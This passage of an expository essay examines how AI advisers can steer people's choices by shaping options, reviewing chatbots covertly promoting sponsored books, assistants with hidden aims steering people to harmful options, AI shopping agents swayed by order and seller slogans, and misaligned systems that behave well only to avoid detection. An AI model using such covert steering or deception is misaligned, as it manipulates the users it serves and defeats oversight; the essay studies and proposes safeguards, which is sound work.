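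This protection is weaker when half of patients need treatment. The AI could then persuade the principal to treat either the 1 per cent or the 99 per cent, since both reports could fit her data. When few patients need treatment and she can also limit how informative the characteristics are, a principal with moderate trust in the AI does best to choose characteristics that can identify patients who definitely need treatment and that leave the rest in one group. The AI's advice can then be decisive for treating someone but never against it.

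The model covers false reports, but an AI system can also steer a choice by truthfully describing a set of options it has influenced. The model also assumes that the misaligned AI wants exactly the opposite of what the principal wants. A system that only wanted to sell booking software would have no reason to do the principal as much harm as possible, so the worst case overstates the danger it poses.

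Fudenberg and Liang also describe a 2024 model by Chen and colleagues in which the principal tests the AI by giving it many tasks without saying which are real. If the AI's memory is imperfect and she can run enough tests, a misaligned system either eventually reveals its misalignment or behaves well to avoid detection. In that model, she can do as well as if she had known from the start which systems to trust.

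## What have experiments found when AI systems present or face the options?

In the largest of these experiments, chatbots told to promote certain books got most readers to choose one of them, and few readers noticed. But the chatbots had to show every book their searches returned, and no published experiment appears to have let an AI system decide which options to leave out. When researchers let AI systems choose between products, many of the systems reacted far more strongly than people did to ratings, prices and sales slogans, and one almost always picked the product it was shown first.

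### A chatbot with books to sell

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 e-book readers in the United States to pick one book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, which the readers expected to receive. Software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so on average they were no better or worse than the others. The researchers ran two experiments and registered their predictions and methods beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results later.

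Some readers used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models from 2025: DeepSeek v3.2, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it got five books, one of them sponsored, and showed all five.

The chatbots followed one of four sets of instructions. One group listed the sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. A second promoted the sponsored books as strongly as it could without mentioning the sponsorship. A third also promoted them strongly, but readers got a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label. The fourth promoted them subtly, so that readers wouldn't suspect anything.

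| What the reader used | Chose a sponsored book | Kept the book instead of $1 | Noticed any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 33.1% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 30.3% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that promoted strongly | 61.2% | 37.6% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that promoted strongly, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
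| Chatbot that promoted subtly | 40.7% | 38.2% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

A reader who picked at random would have chosen a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time, so putting the book first had little effect by itself. The text the chatbot wrote had a large effect. Assuming strong promotion put nobody off a sponsored book, it led nearly half of the readers who would otherwise have chosen a different book to choose a sponsored one. Salvi and colleagues found no reliable differences between the five models.

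The detection score is the share of the books a reader named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Readers who noticed no bias score zero, and the overall score is low mainly because most readers noticed none. Among those who did notice strong promotion, an average of 80 per cent of the books they named were sponsored.

Compared with neutral descriptions, strong promotion raised the share of readers choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points, while subtle promotion raised it by only 14. With subtle promotion, however, readers were hardly more likely to notice a bias than on the search page.

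The warning and labels helped readers recognize the promotion but may not have changed many choices. The drop from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent could be due to chance, though the data are also compatible with a drop of up to 15 points.

### Playing down the other books

Salvi and colleagues also studied how the chatbots promoted the books. Under the strong instructions, the chatbots described nearly every sponsored book with superlatives or emotional language. They added caveats and warnings to the other books 55 percentage points more often than to the sponsored ones, and described them flatly 42 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Provably false praise was rare and only 3 points more common for sponsored books.

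Readers chose a sponsored book most often when the chatbot had played down the alternatives. Caveats about the other books were most strongly correlated with this choice, followed by flat descriptions and then by claims that the sponsored book suited that particular reader. These are only correlations. The chatbots chose what to write as each conversation went on, so they may have written more caveats for readers who were already easy to persuade.

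The technique resembles offering a weakened rival, except that the chatbot makes only the description of the rival book worse. A reader who looked the book up could therefore correct the impression. Salvi and colleagues asked readers not to look books up elsewhere, which made them more dependent on the chatbot than ordinary shoppers are.

### What did the steering cost the readers?

The number of people who choose a sponsored book doesn't show how much they lost by choosing it. The hospital example measured steering by how much value the director lost. The closest measure in this experiment is whether readers kept their book when offered $1 instead, and they did so about equally often under all five conditions. The results make it unlikely that strong promotion lowered the share who kept their book by more than about 5 percentage points compared with the search page.

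The offer is a coarse test, though. If a reader would have valued one book at $5 but the chatbot talked her into another that she values at $2, she keeps the book in either case, and the test misses the $3 loss. The losses may also have been small because the whole catalogue came from two lists of readers' favourite books of recent decades. Under all five conditions, readers were about equally confident that their book was a good fit.

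Salvi and colleagues then told the readers about the sponsored books and repeated the offer. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in the three groups whose chatbot had promoted books, and by about 1 point in the search group. So a few readers valued their choice less after learning about the sponsorship, but most of those who had kept their book still wanted it.

### Hidden aims in advice about money and feelings

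In an earlier trial, described in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary problems, some about purchases and others about matters such as conflicts with other people. Each problem came with four fixed options, one good and three designed to be harmful. The harmful purchases included a product that didn't exist and one that went far beyond what the buyer needed. People rated the options before and after discussing the problem with an AI assistant.

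One assistant tried to help. A second had a hidden aim and instructions to influence the person covertly. A third had the same kind of aim and a list of established psychological tactics as well.

In the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3 per cent of cases after talking to the second assistant, which had a hidden aim, compared with 12.8 per cent after talking to the helpful one. For purchases, the paper reports 62.3 and 35.8 per cent in its summary but 61.4 and 28.3 per cent in its results section. On either pair of figures, the hidden aim added at least 26 percentage points.

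The list of tactics made no clear difference to how often people switched: 59.6 per cent switched in the purchase problems and 41.5 per cent in the emotional problems. It may have made the assistant's ulterior motive easier to notice. In the purchase problems, 28.9 per cent of people mentioned signs of such a motive in the third assistant, compared with 13.2 per cent for the second. Most people still found both assistants helpful.

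Participants made hypothetical choices, so they had less reason to be careful than people spending real money. In both this trial and the book experiments, the researchers also told the AI to steer people's choices. The results therefore show what AI systems can do when given that aim, but they aren't evidence that a system would acquire it in training.

### What if the AI wrote the menu?

Sabour and colleagues fixed the four options in advance. In the book experiments, the chatbot wrote its own search terms, so it had some influence over the results, but it had to show all five and a random draw decided which was sponsored. Both studies therefore measure persuasion towards one option in a given set, not the effect of an AI system leaving options out, weakening them or putting the same item into all of them. No published experiment appears to have varied these things, though one may exist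 in such a young field.

*Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) comes closest, but it presents a theoretical model rather than an experiment. The model describes how users trade off the effort of explaining what they want against relying on the set of options an AI system selects.

In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) asked 348 people to pick 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150. All of them could choose from the full catalogue, but some saw it in random order, some in an order ChatGPT chose for everyone, and some in an order it chose for them personally. The order made almost no difference to how unusual or varied people's picks were, which fits the small effect of placement in the book experiments. But Matz and colleagues compared whole collections, so putting a film at the top could still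 have made people more likely to pick it.

The book experiments probably understate how much a system could steer readers if it controlled the menu. If the chatbot could have shown only sponsored books, every reader who picked from its list would have picked a sponsored book, however the chatbot described them. Researchers could test this by letting a chatbot with a hidden aim select the five books itself, then asking each reader to compare the chosen book with the best of those left out. This would measure the reader's loss directly, which the offer of $1 couldn't do.

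### How current assistants ask users to choose

AI coding assistants already give their users options to choose from. If a user asks for a new program, the assistant may ask which database to use and list some candidates. In the system that Anthropic provides for its Claude models, Claude writes both the questions and the options. The developer's application only displays them and returns the user's answer, and Claude pauses until the answer arrives. Claude can also allow the user to select several options for a question.

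Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, has had instructions to offer two or three mutually exclusive choices, with the one it recommends listed first and labeled as recommended. In one version, the model was also instructed to assume the recommended answer if the user skipped a question.

The recommended option can be listed first, labelled and set as the default at the same time. Defaults had some of the largest effects of the methods that work on people, so the rule for what happens when a user skips a question may matter more than the option's position. The label at least shows the user which option the assistant favours.

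Users can also give an answer that isn't on the menu. *Structured Input Showdown*, a developer's comparison of three coding assistants, reports that Claude Code allows at most four options per question and automatically adds "Other". The other two, Codex and Cursor, offer such menus only while planning, according to the same comparison. Cunningham, in *Refine request_user_input TUI interactions and option UX*, describes an early-2026 change that let Codex users answer "Other" or "None".

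An "Other" box gives the user something like the right to amend a proposal, which is the right that most limits the agent's power in the setter model. But a user who has never heard of a better database can't type its name. These documents describe how the menus work but include no figures on how often users take the recommended option or whether it is the best one for them.

### When an AI system makes the choice

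An AI system can also be the principal, as when a shopper asks one to buy a kettle and it chooses among products that sellers have described. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in this role. Each model controlled a web browser with two similar products open in separate tabs and had to put the better one in the shopping cart. In some trials, the researchers added a line under one product's name, such as "This product is a best seller!" They ran more than 80,000 trials, and 30 people made the same kind of choice 50 times each.

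The table shows how much each feature changed the chance that a model chose a product, in percentage points. A negative number in the first column means the model tended to prefer the product it saw second.

| Model (year of release) | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Added line | Added line, with equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 17 | 62 | 25 | 13 | 53 |
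| o3 (2025) | 13 | 78 | 15 | 8 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | −9 | 47 | 33 | 37 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | −2 | 49 | 34 | 31 | 56 |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 2 | 61 | 24 | 19 | 39 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 5 | 65 | 30 | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano (2025) | 89 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) | −35 | 8 | 9 | 1 | −6 |
| People | 4 | 5 | 9 | 10 | Not tested |

The other models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, from 2024, and GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, all from 2025. Newer models may behave differently.

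A strong reaction can be reasonable. A shopper who has expressed no preferences would probably want the cheaper or better-rated of two similar kettles. Some of the added lines contain real information, such as an offer of two for the price of one or a statement that the product can't be returned. The line with the largest effect was a claim that Wirecutter, a product-review site, had made the product its top pick. If true, this would be a reason to buy the product, but the models had only the seller's page as evidence.

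The order in which products were shown also affected the models' choices, though order is no reason to prefer a product. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the first product nearly every time, so anyone who controlled the order could have decided nearly all its purchases. When two products had the same rating, order affected 13 of the 17 models, and most of those favoured the product shown second. An agent would therefore have to know which model it was dealing with to steer its choice through order.

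The comparison with people is rough. There were only 30 participants, and only the added line had an effect on them that clearly differed from zero. Cherep and colleagues had also chosen pairs of similar products, so people may often have chosen by personal taste.

Most of the models behaved as if they checked one feature at a time. When ratings differed, they had the most influence on the choice. When ratings were equal, price had the most influence, and its effect on Llama 4 Maverick rose from 30 points to 93. When price was equal too, the added line often determined the choice. Larger gaps in price or rating had little more effect than small ones. An agent facing such a model could therefore beat a rival product by making that rival only slightly worse on whichever feature the model checks first.

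The person who delegates the purchase can limit this influence with a short instruction, but an overly strong one can leave the model open to another kind. Cherep and colleagues gave six of the models a sentence about the user. When it said that the user distrusted expert recommendations, the added lines had almost no effect. When it said that the user valued such recommendations highly, the models followed them almost every time and mostly disregarded price and rating.

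AI systems may also have biases of their own. In a second study, Matz and colleagues took pairs of Facebook pages that a person already followed and asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which of the two they should follow next. The model tended to pick the more popular page, but less so when it had a description of the person. A system with this bias might leave unusual options off a shortlist without favouring any particular option.

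### Adding a copy of an option

Anyone who can add options to an AI system's choices may gain more from adding a near-copy of an existing option than an unrelated one. Rajput and colleagues compared the two in October 2026, in the text-labelling experiment described earlier. They mainly tested the commercial model jev-1.13.0, and the texts included customers' messages to a bank.

The researchers started with two labels, the right one and its strongest wrong rival, and then added a third. For the bank messages, adding an unrelated label changed which label ranked first in 5 to 6 per cent of cases, while adding a paraphrase of the wrong label changed it in 15 per cent. Among messages where the model had been unsure to begin with, the figures were 14 to 16 per cent for an unrelated label and 31 per cent for a paraphrase. The model's answers also vary slightly when it gets the same question twice,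 so some of these changes would have happened without the third label.

The paraphrase took most of its probability from the label it copied, and ended up with roughly a third of their combined probability. An agent could use this against a rival option. Suppose such a model gives the hospital's staffing plan 55 per cent and the booking system 45 per cent. If the adviser adds a reworded copy of the staffing plan and the same pattern holds, the original falls to about 36 per cent and the copy gets about 19. The booking system now has the highest probability, although it is still at 45 per cent.

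Adding options to steer the choice works only if the system acts on the option it gives the highest probability. The evidence comes from experiments on sorting texts, not choosing plans. Rajput and colleagues almost eliminated the effect by asking the model a separate yes-or-no question about each label, but it then picked the right label 8.7 percentage points less often.

### Are sellers already adapting to AI buyers?

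If AI systems react this predictably, sellers have a reason to write for them. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) looked for signs that sellers do so in more than six million listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, decided whether to select each product. The researchers then measured how much a listing's text helped a second model, Llama 3.1 8B from 2024, to predict that decision.

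Frey and Ethayarajh found that the decision was considerably easier to predict from listings that appeared after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Predictability rose by more than 40 per cent of the largest possible increase, but people got little or no additional information from the newer listings. They found no such change in the regulated text they used for comparison, and the spread of AI-assisted writing couldn't explain the increase.

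A clearer listing can also make a rejection easier to predict, so a more predictable decision isn't necessarily favourable. Listings with more of this information did have more customer reviews, a rough sign of sales, but only after ChatGPT's release. Sellers could have produced the same pattern without having AI systems in mind, by copying whatever was selling well.

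## When is shaping the options manipulation, and when is it help?

An agent that proposes options can't avoid influencing the choice, so if shaping the options were always manipulation, all advice would be manipulation. If the hospital adviser knows of 200 ways to shorten waiting times, he has to pick a few for his paper, put them in some order and describe them, and each of these steps can change what the director does. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that AI systems are never neutral either, because whatever structures people's interactions makes some actions easier and others harder.

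Philosophers have therefore tried to define manipulation by how the influence works or by what the influencer is trying to do. They disagree, and some ways of steering a principal against her interests don't count as manipulation under several of their definitions.

### What makes an influence manipulative?

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that subverts another person's power to decide. Persuasion openly appeals to a person's reasons, while coercion openly leaves her only one acceptable option. Their article *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* adds that online manipulation works by exploiting weaknesses in how people decide. An adviser who secretly leaves out the staffing plan is hiding his influence, but he exploits a weakness only if relying on an expert counts as one.

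Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, objects to defining manipulation as hidden influence, because manipulation can happen in plain sight. Buyers at a house viewing may know that the estate agent is using the smell of fresh cookies to win them over, and people who struggle to cancel a subscription often know that the company made it tedious on purpose. Many hidden influences are also harmless. Klenk worries, too, that the definition shifts the burden to victims by implying that they could end the manipulation if they spotted it.

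The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect and deliberate. This definition fits a default that works because nobody gets round to changing it. It fits the omission of an option less well, because the director may think carefully and correctly about the plans she is shown.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly distinguishes manipulation, which circumvents or weakens someone's capacity to reason, from rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence withstands her scrutiny. Every statement in the adviser's paper could withstand scrutiny even though it omits the best plan. His paper still isn't rational persuasion by this definition, because he must also be open about his goal.

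The philosopher Robert Noggle looks at intentions instead. In his view, a manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that the manipulator regards as mistaken. In Klenk's own account, manipulators are indifferent to whether their method shows the other person reasons for the choice. They choose the method because it works.

Kenton and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, wrote a definition for AI systems that doesn't require intent. A system's message is manipulative if the person responds in a way that benefits the system, and does so for one of these reasons:

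- the message bypassed her deliberation
- it gave her a faulty belief, desire or emotion
- it put her under pressure, by attaching a cost to refusal

Developers can use the system's training objective to judge what benefits it. Kenton and colleagues admit that this definition of deception may be too broad, since it could cover a joke or a story with a twist. They also say that an AI system can deceive by withholding information. If a list omits a staffing plan, and the director concludes that none exists and acts on that belief in a way that benefits the system, the system has deceived her even though every line on the list is true.

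The table applies these definitions to the hospital example, assuming that the adviser, or an AI system in his place, keeps quiet about his aim and that the director can see what each plan contains and costs.

| Definition | Leaving out or weakening a plan | The booking system in every plan | Decoys, order, wording and defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Manipulation | Doubtful, since only his motive is hidden | Manipulation if she doesn't notice |
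| Failing to engage reason | Doubtful, since she reasons well about what she sees | Doubtful, for the same reason | Usually manipulation |
| Intending a mistake | Manipulation if he wants her to think she has seen the best plans | Manipulation only if he wants her to think the system is necessary | Manipulation if he wants her to misjudge a plan |
| Indifference | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
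| Kenton and colleagues (for AI systems) | Manipulation, through a false belief | Arguably manipulation, through pressure | Manipulation if it bypasses her deliberation |

The definitions differ most over the shared item. The director knows that every plan includes the system and that it makes her worse off by 1. She has no false belief, and she is right to accept the best plan on offer. Oregon's voters knew that the superintendent had left a smaller budget off the ballot. If pressure or indifference isn't enough to count as manipulation, he had power over them but didn't manipulate them, and a principal can lose a great deal without being manipulated.

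*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sets out four possible criteria for manipulation and the difficulty with each, but doesn't settle on a definition.

| Criterion | Question about the AI system | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Does influencing people increase its reward in training? | It may never act on the incentive |
| Intent | Does it in effect plan how the influence will serve an objective? | Researchers don't agree on how to measure this |
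| Covertness | Are people unaware of how it is trying to change them? | It isn't clear what people need to know about the system |
| Harm | Would people be better off without the influence? | People disagree about which changes are harmful |

Harm is hard to define even when everyone agrees on what the plans are worth. An adviser who offers only the booking system leaves the director 3 worse off than if he had offered the full list, but 2 better off than if she had received no advice and done nothing.

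### A doctor who leaves out a treatment she thinks useless

Suppose a doctor doesn't mention a treatment because she is convinced it doesn't work. By Noggle's definition she isn't manipulating the patient, even if she is wrong, because she is trying to give him an accurate picture. The hidden-influence definition is harder to apply. The patient doesn't know she has shortened the list, but it would be odd to say she has subverted his power to decide.

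British law gives doctors some freedom in choosing which treatments to present. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about reasonable alternative treatments. A doctor may use her professional judgement to decide which ones are reasonable, as long as a responsible body of medical opinion supports her. The court gave the example of a doctor who considers ten treatments and judges four reasonable. She must discuss those four with the patient but not the other six.

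But calling a treatment "useless" can involve a judgement about what matters to the patient. A patient loses nothing when his doctor leaves out a treatment that never works. If the treatment helps one patient in fifty and has harsh side effects, the doctor may think it useless, while a patient with no other hope would want to try it. Under Noggle's definition, she isn't manipulating him in either case as long as she is sincere. In the second case, though, she has made a decision that depends on the patient's values, and he doesn't know there was one to make.

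### An adviser who admits that every plan includes his project

Suppose the hospital adviser writes on his first page that he wants the booking system sold and has put it into every plan. His influence is no longer hidden. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't.

Whether the director really agrees to the system depends on what else she could have. If she can ask for the staffing plan without the system and the adviser will write that version, she is free to refuse the system. If he won't write it and nobody else can, she accepts the system only because rejecting the whole paper would be worse.

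That resembles coercion, but it doesn't quite fit the definition Carroll and colleagues take from the philosopher Allen Wood, in which the coercer leaves only one acceptable choice. The director can still choose between more staff and longer hours, but she has no acceptable way to avoid the system. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a search engine could have this kind of coercive power over users who depend on it, if it hid some results to serve its own objectives.

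The adviser's honesty therefore changes how we should describe his conduct more than it changes the outcome. The director loses 1 whether or not he tells her, unless she can use the information to get a better plan. Disclosure may not change many choices either, judging by the labels on sponsored books.

The case also bears on a dispute about why manipulation is wrong. Susser and colleagues argue that it undermines autonomy, a person's ability to govern her own life. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their work, argues that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, so researchers would have to test whether manipulation reduces autonomy in practice. If the reply is right, a director could be fully in charge of her decision and still have good reason to complain about the options.

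### An AI system with no intentions

Suppose a company trains an AI system on users' approval, and the options the system offers come to favour the company's products, although nobody planned this. This is not manipulation by Noggle's definition, because nobody intended the users to make a mistake.

Klenk thinks this misses a form of manipulation. His example is software that tests several versions of a web page and automatically adopts the most effective one. The winning version may use a manipulative design that the site's owner never asked for. Klenk judges a design by its function, so a menu is manipulative if its function is to get products bought rather than to show users reasons for buying them.

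To detect this, Klenk suggests comparing what the system produced with what it would have produced if its aim had been to show people reasons. This is easier with a menu than with a conversation, because a menu is a list whose items can be counted. An auditor could give the same requests to another company's system and count how often each system lists the first company's products. If they appeared in 60 per cent of the first company's menus and 20 per cent of the other's, the gap would be evidence of a slant but not proof, since the users might already own some of the first company's products that work well with its others.

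Definitions that don't require intent can cover too much. Klenk sees a risk that every generative AI system would count as manipulative. Carroll and colleagues find it odd to call it manipulation when a system tries something covert and harmful once, while exploring at random, but doesn't do it consistently. The comparison is still useful to a user who wants to know whether to trust a menu, whatever we call the result.

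### When a shorter list improves the choice

In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023), 2,751 people sorted pictures into 16 categories. People working alone were right 76.0 per cent of the time, and an image classifier 84.8 per cent. The researchers used the classifier to shorten the list of categories for each picture, and people had to choose from the shorter list.

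They built the lists with a method called conformal prediction, which lets the designer choose how often the right label will be missing. The designer runs the classifier on pictures with known labels (120 in this study) and records the confidence it assigned to each right label. The designer then sets a cutoff that nearly all the right labels pass. For a new picture, the list contains every label that passes the cutoff. If the new pictures resemble the old ones, the right label will be missing about as often as the designer intended.

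Shortening the list makes the choice easier but makes some right answers impossible. Write *α* for the share of lists that lack the right label and *a* for how often people choose correctly when it is there. Their overall accuracy is

(1 − *α*)*a*.

To beat the 76 per cent that people managed alone, people choosing from the list would have to be right more than 80 per cent of the time when *α* is 5 per cent, and more than 95 per cent of the time when *α* is 20 per cent. If *α* were above 24 per cent, even perfect choices wouldn't be enough.

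Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that people labelling pictures were more accurate with shorter lists that still contained the right label, except when the pictures were very easy. They also found that people did worse when they could answer "Other" and pick a label that wasn't on the list. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) points to the reason. People with this option got the answer wrong when the right label was on the list more often than they found the right label when it wasn't. An "Other" box can protect people from a slanted list, but it can make them less accurate when the list is good.

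*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to a series of decisions. In the study, 1,600 people each played ten rounds of a game about a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player chose one burning tile to put out. An AI system scored the burning tiles, and the player could choose only among those that scored close to the best.

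Straitouri and colleagues varied how close a tile had to be for the player to choose it. At one extreme the player could choose any burning tile, and at the other only the one the AI system ranked first. With the best setting in between, players did 29.65 per cent better than people playing without help and 2.31 per cent better than the AI system alone, on a measure based on how many tiles caught fire. Most of the improvement therefore came from the system's ranking, and the players' own judgement added a little. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only a single toy game.

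The evidence that long lists are harmful in themselves is less consistent. In 2000 Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported an experiment in a grocery shop. Of the shoppers who stopped at a display of six jams, 30 per cent later bought one, compared with 3 per cent of those who stopped at a display of 24. Psychologists call this effect choice overload. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd pooled 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between studies.

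Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman replied in 2015 that the effect of long lists varies around the average. In their meta-analysis, long lists caused more trouble when the options were complex, the decision was difficult or people were unsure what they wanted. A hospital director choosing among complicated plans may fit that description. But these studies mostly measured whether people bought something or felt satisfied, not whether they chose the best option. They give an adviser some reason to write a short menu, but they don't justify filling it with the plans he prefers.

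In the picture and fire experiments, shortening the list was help because the researchers designed the lists to serve the person choosing, and they could measure how well the lists did so by counting wrong labels and burnt tiles. Nobody gained if a player put out one tile instead of another.

A known error rate doesn't make an agent's shortlist helpful if the agent has the wrong aim. Suppose an AI system shortlists suppliers for each of 100 purchases, and one supplier has the best product for ten of them. If the system leaves that product out in five of the ten cases and makes no other mistakes, the best option is missing from only 5 per cent of the shortlists, but the supplier gets no chance at half the sales it deserved. To detect a slant, a principal needs to know how often the system leaves out each kind of option, as well as its overall error rate.

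The director can't learn either figure from a single staffing decision, because nobody has a set of similar hospitals for which the best plan is already known. She has to judge whether a short list is help mainly by who wrote it and what they stood to gain.

### Would a slanted menu break EU law?

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

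An AI system that concealed an effective treatment to promote its maker's product could meet all of these conditions. A chatbot that steers readers towards a sponsored novel would probably not cause significant harm. If the hospital's system openly included the booking software in every plan, the director could still make an informed decision about the plans it offered, so the ban would be hard to apply even though she ended up worse off. Article 5 also doesn't apply to a human adviser who steers her without using an AI system.

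A menu that became slanted in training is harder to classify. The Act covers systems whose objective or effect is to distort behaviour, but it also describes the manipulative techniques as purposeful. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which appeared before the Act became law, proposed interpreting that word through the system's incentives, intent and covertness, partly to separate deliberate manipulation from incidental cases. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that a court could instead attribute an intention to the system based on what its designers or users intended, what the product is for, or what effects were foreseeable. If foreseeable effects are enough, a company that knew its menus favoured its own products and kept selling the system would struggle to argue that the slant was an accident.

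## Which safeguards work, and what do they cost?

The best-supported safeguards are giving the decider a better fallback and adding a second adviser who gains by contradicting the first. The evidence for most others comes from formal models or from experiments on slightly different questions. A safeguard also has to fit the method of steering. For example, shuffling the order of the plans doesn't help a hospital director if the adviser has left out the best plan.

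| How the agent steers | Safeguard | Main cost | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves options out | The principal's own list, written first | Time, some knowledge of the field | Experiments on related tasks |
| Leaves options out | The right to amend | The agent may study the problem less | Formal models |
| Leaves options out | A better fallback | Paying for an alternative she may never use | Oregon's school votes |
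| Weakens rivals | A separate advocate for each option | Several staffs instead of one | Models, history, experiments with AI advisers |
| Puts one item into every option | The best option with the item struck out | The agent may stop offering good options | Reasoning only |
| Changes the presentation | Random order, pairs, a common format | Time, which grows quickly with the number of options | Experiments on some of the parts |

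### Writing a list before reading the menu

If a director lists her own options before she reads the adviser's paper, she will notice if it leaves out one of them, such as hiring staff. Her list should come first because seeing someone else's answer narrows what people think of. In 1991 David Jansson and Steven Smith reported that designers who saw an example before starting copied its features, including its flaws.

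Her list will still have gaps. Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Ralph Keeney found in 2008 that people listing their aims for a decision left out nearly half of the aims they later recognized as their own. If she forgets an aim, such as keeping experienced nurses, she may miss every plan that would serve it. Asking other people helps if they don't all miss the same plans. Nobody appears to have tested how well such lists protect a principal from an adviser trying to steer her.

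The list can't stop the adviser from offering a bad version of the staffing plan. To prevent that, the director needs an alternative to his paper. Oregon's superintendents lost much of their power over voters when the state improved the fallback, and the director can improve hers by keeping another specialist on call. In the earlier example, a specialist stopped the adviser from selling her the system alone, which was worth 5 to her. He had to offer it with the staffing plan, and the two together were worth 7, so access to the specialist was worth up to 2 to her. But because the adviser makes the better offer, she never uses the specialist, and a finance office looking for savings will think the fee is wasted.

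### Why a principal might give up the right to amend

In the setter model, a voter who can amend a budget of 16 to 10 no longer has to worry about the fallback. Yet the US House of Representatives often gives up this right by considering a committee's bill under a closed rule, which forbids amendments. In 1987 the political scientists Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel offered an explanation. Finding out what a policy would do takes work, and committee members have less reason to do that work if the House will rewrite their bill to suit itself.

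Suppose a hospital needs either 10 or 20 more nurses, with equal probability. The director decides how many to hire, but only her adviser can find out how many are needed, and he always wants 2 more than that. Each of them considers one nurse above their preferred number as bad as one below it. If he doesn't study the question, she hires 15, which is either 5 too many or 5 too few.

If she can amend his proposal, she will use his findings to hire exactly the right number, which is 2 fewer than he wants. Without a study, the result would be 5 away from what he wants on average, so studying brings the result 3 closer to what he wants. If she can only accept his proposal or hire 15, he will propose 12 or 22, whichever is 2 more than the right number. She will accept, because hiring 2 too many is better than being off by 5. He then gets exactly what he wants, so studying brings the result 5 closer.

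| What the study costs him | Her error if she can amend | Her error if she can't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 |

So she should give up the right to amend only if his aims are close to hers and keeping it would stop him from doing the work. If he wanted 6 nurses too many, she would do better to hire 15 than to accept his proposal of 16 or 26. Gilligan and Krehbiel likewise found that restricting amendments isn't worthwhile when a committee's wishes are far from those of the House. They also identified a second loss from allowing amendments, since a committee that expects them has reason to describe the facts vaguely.

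The claim that restricting amendments encourages expertise is mostly a theoretical result. Political scientists disagree about whether the U.S. House restricts them for that reason or because the majority party wants to protect its bills. In 2001 Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in a model that the House could keep the right to amend and still learn everything two committees know, if the committees want to move policy in opposite directions. But the committees already have their knowledge, so the model doesn't address what acquiring it takes.

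### Giving each option its own advocate

A single adviser who writes every plan also decides which plans get careful work. The director got 8.4 on average when the adviser split ten drafts evenly between staffing and the booking system, compared with 6.5 when the adviser spent nine on the system. Two advocates with equal time would give her that even split. A loyal adviser would have spent all ten drafts on staffing and got her 9.1. Equal time therefore wastes some effort on the less promising plan, but it lowers her result by only 0.7, compared with 2.6 for the steering.

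In 1999, Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole gave another reason for dividing the work. Suppose the person who decides can base an investigator's reward only on the decision she makes. If one investigator looks into both plans, strong evidence for one can cancel strong evidence for the other, so he gains little by finding both. Two advocates, each rewarded when their own case succeeds, have more reason to keep looking.

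The political scientist Alexander George proposed a system of this kind for American foreign policy in 1972 and called it multiple advocacy. He set three conditions:

- no great inequality among the advocates in power, competence, information, staff or bargaining skill
- participation by the president, or someone acting at that level, to keep the contest fair
- enough time for the argument

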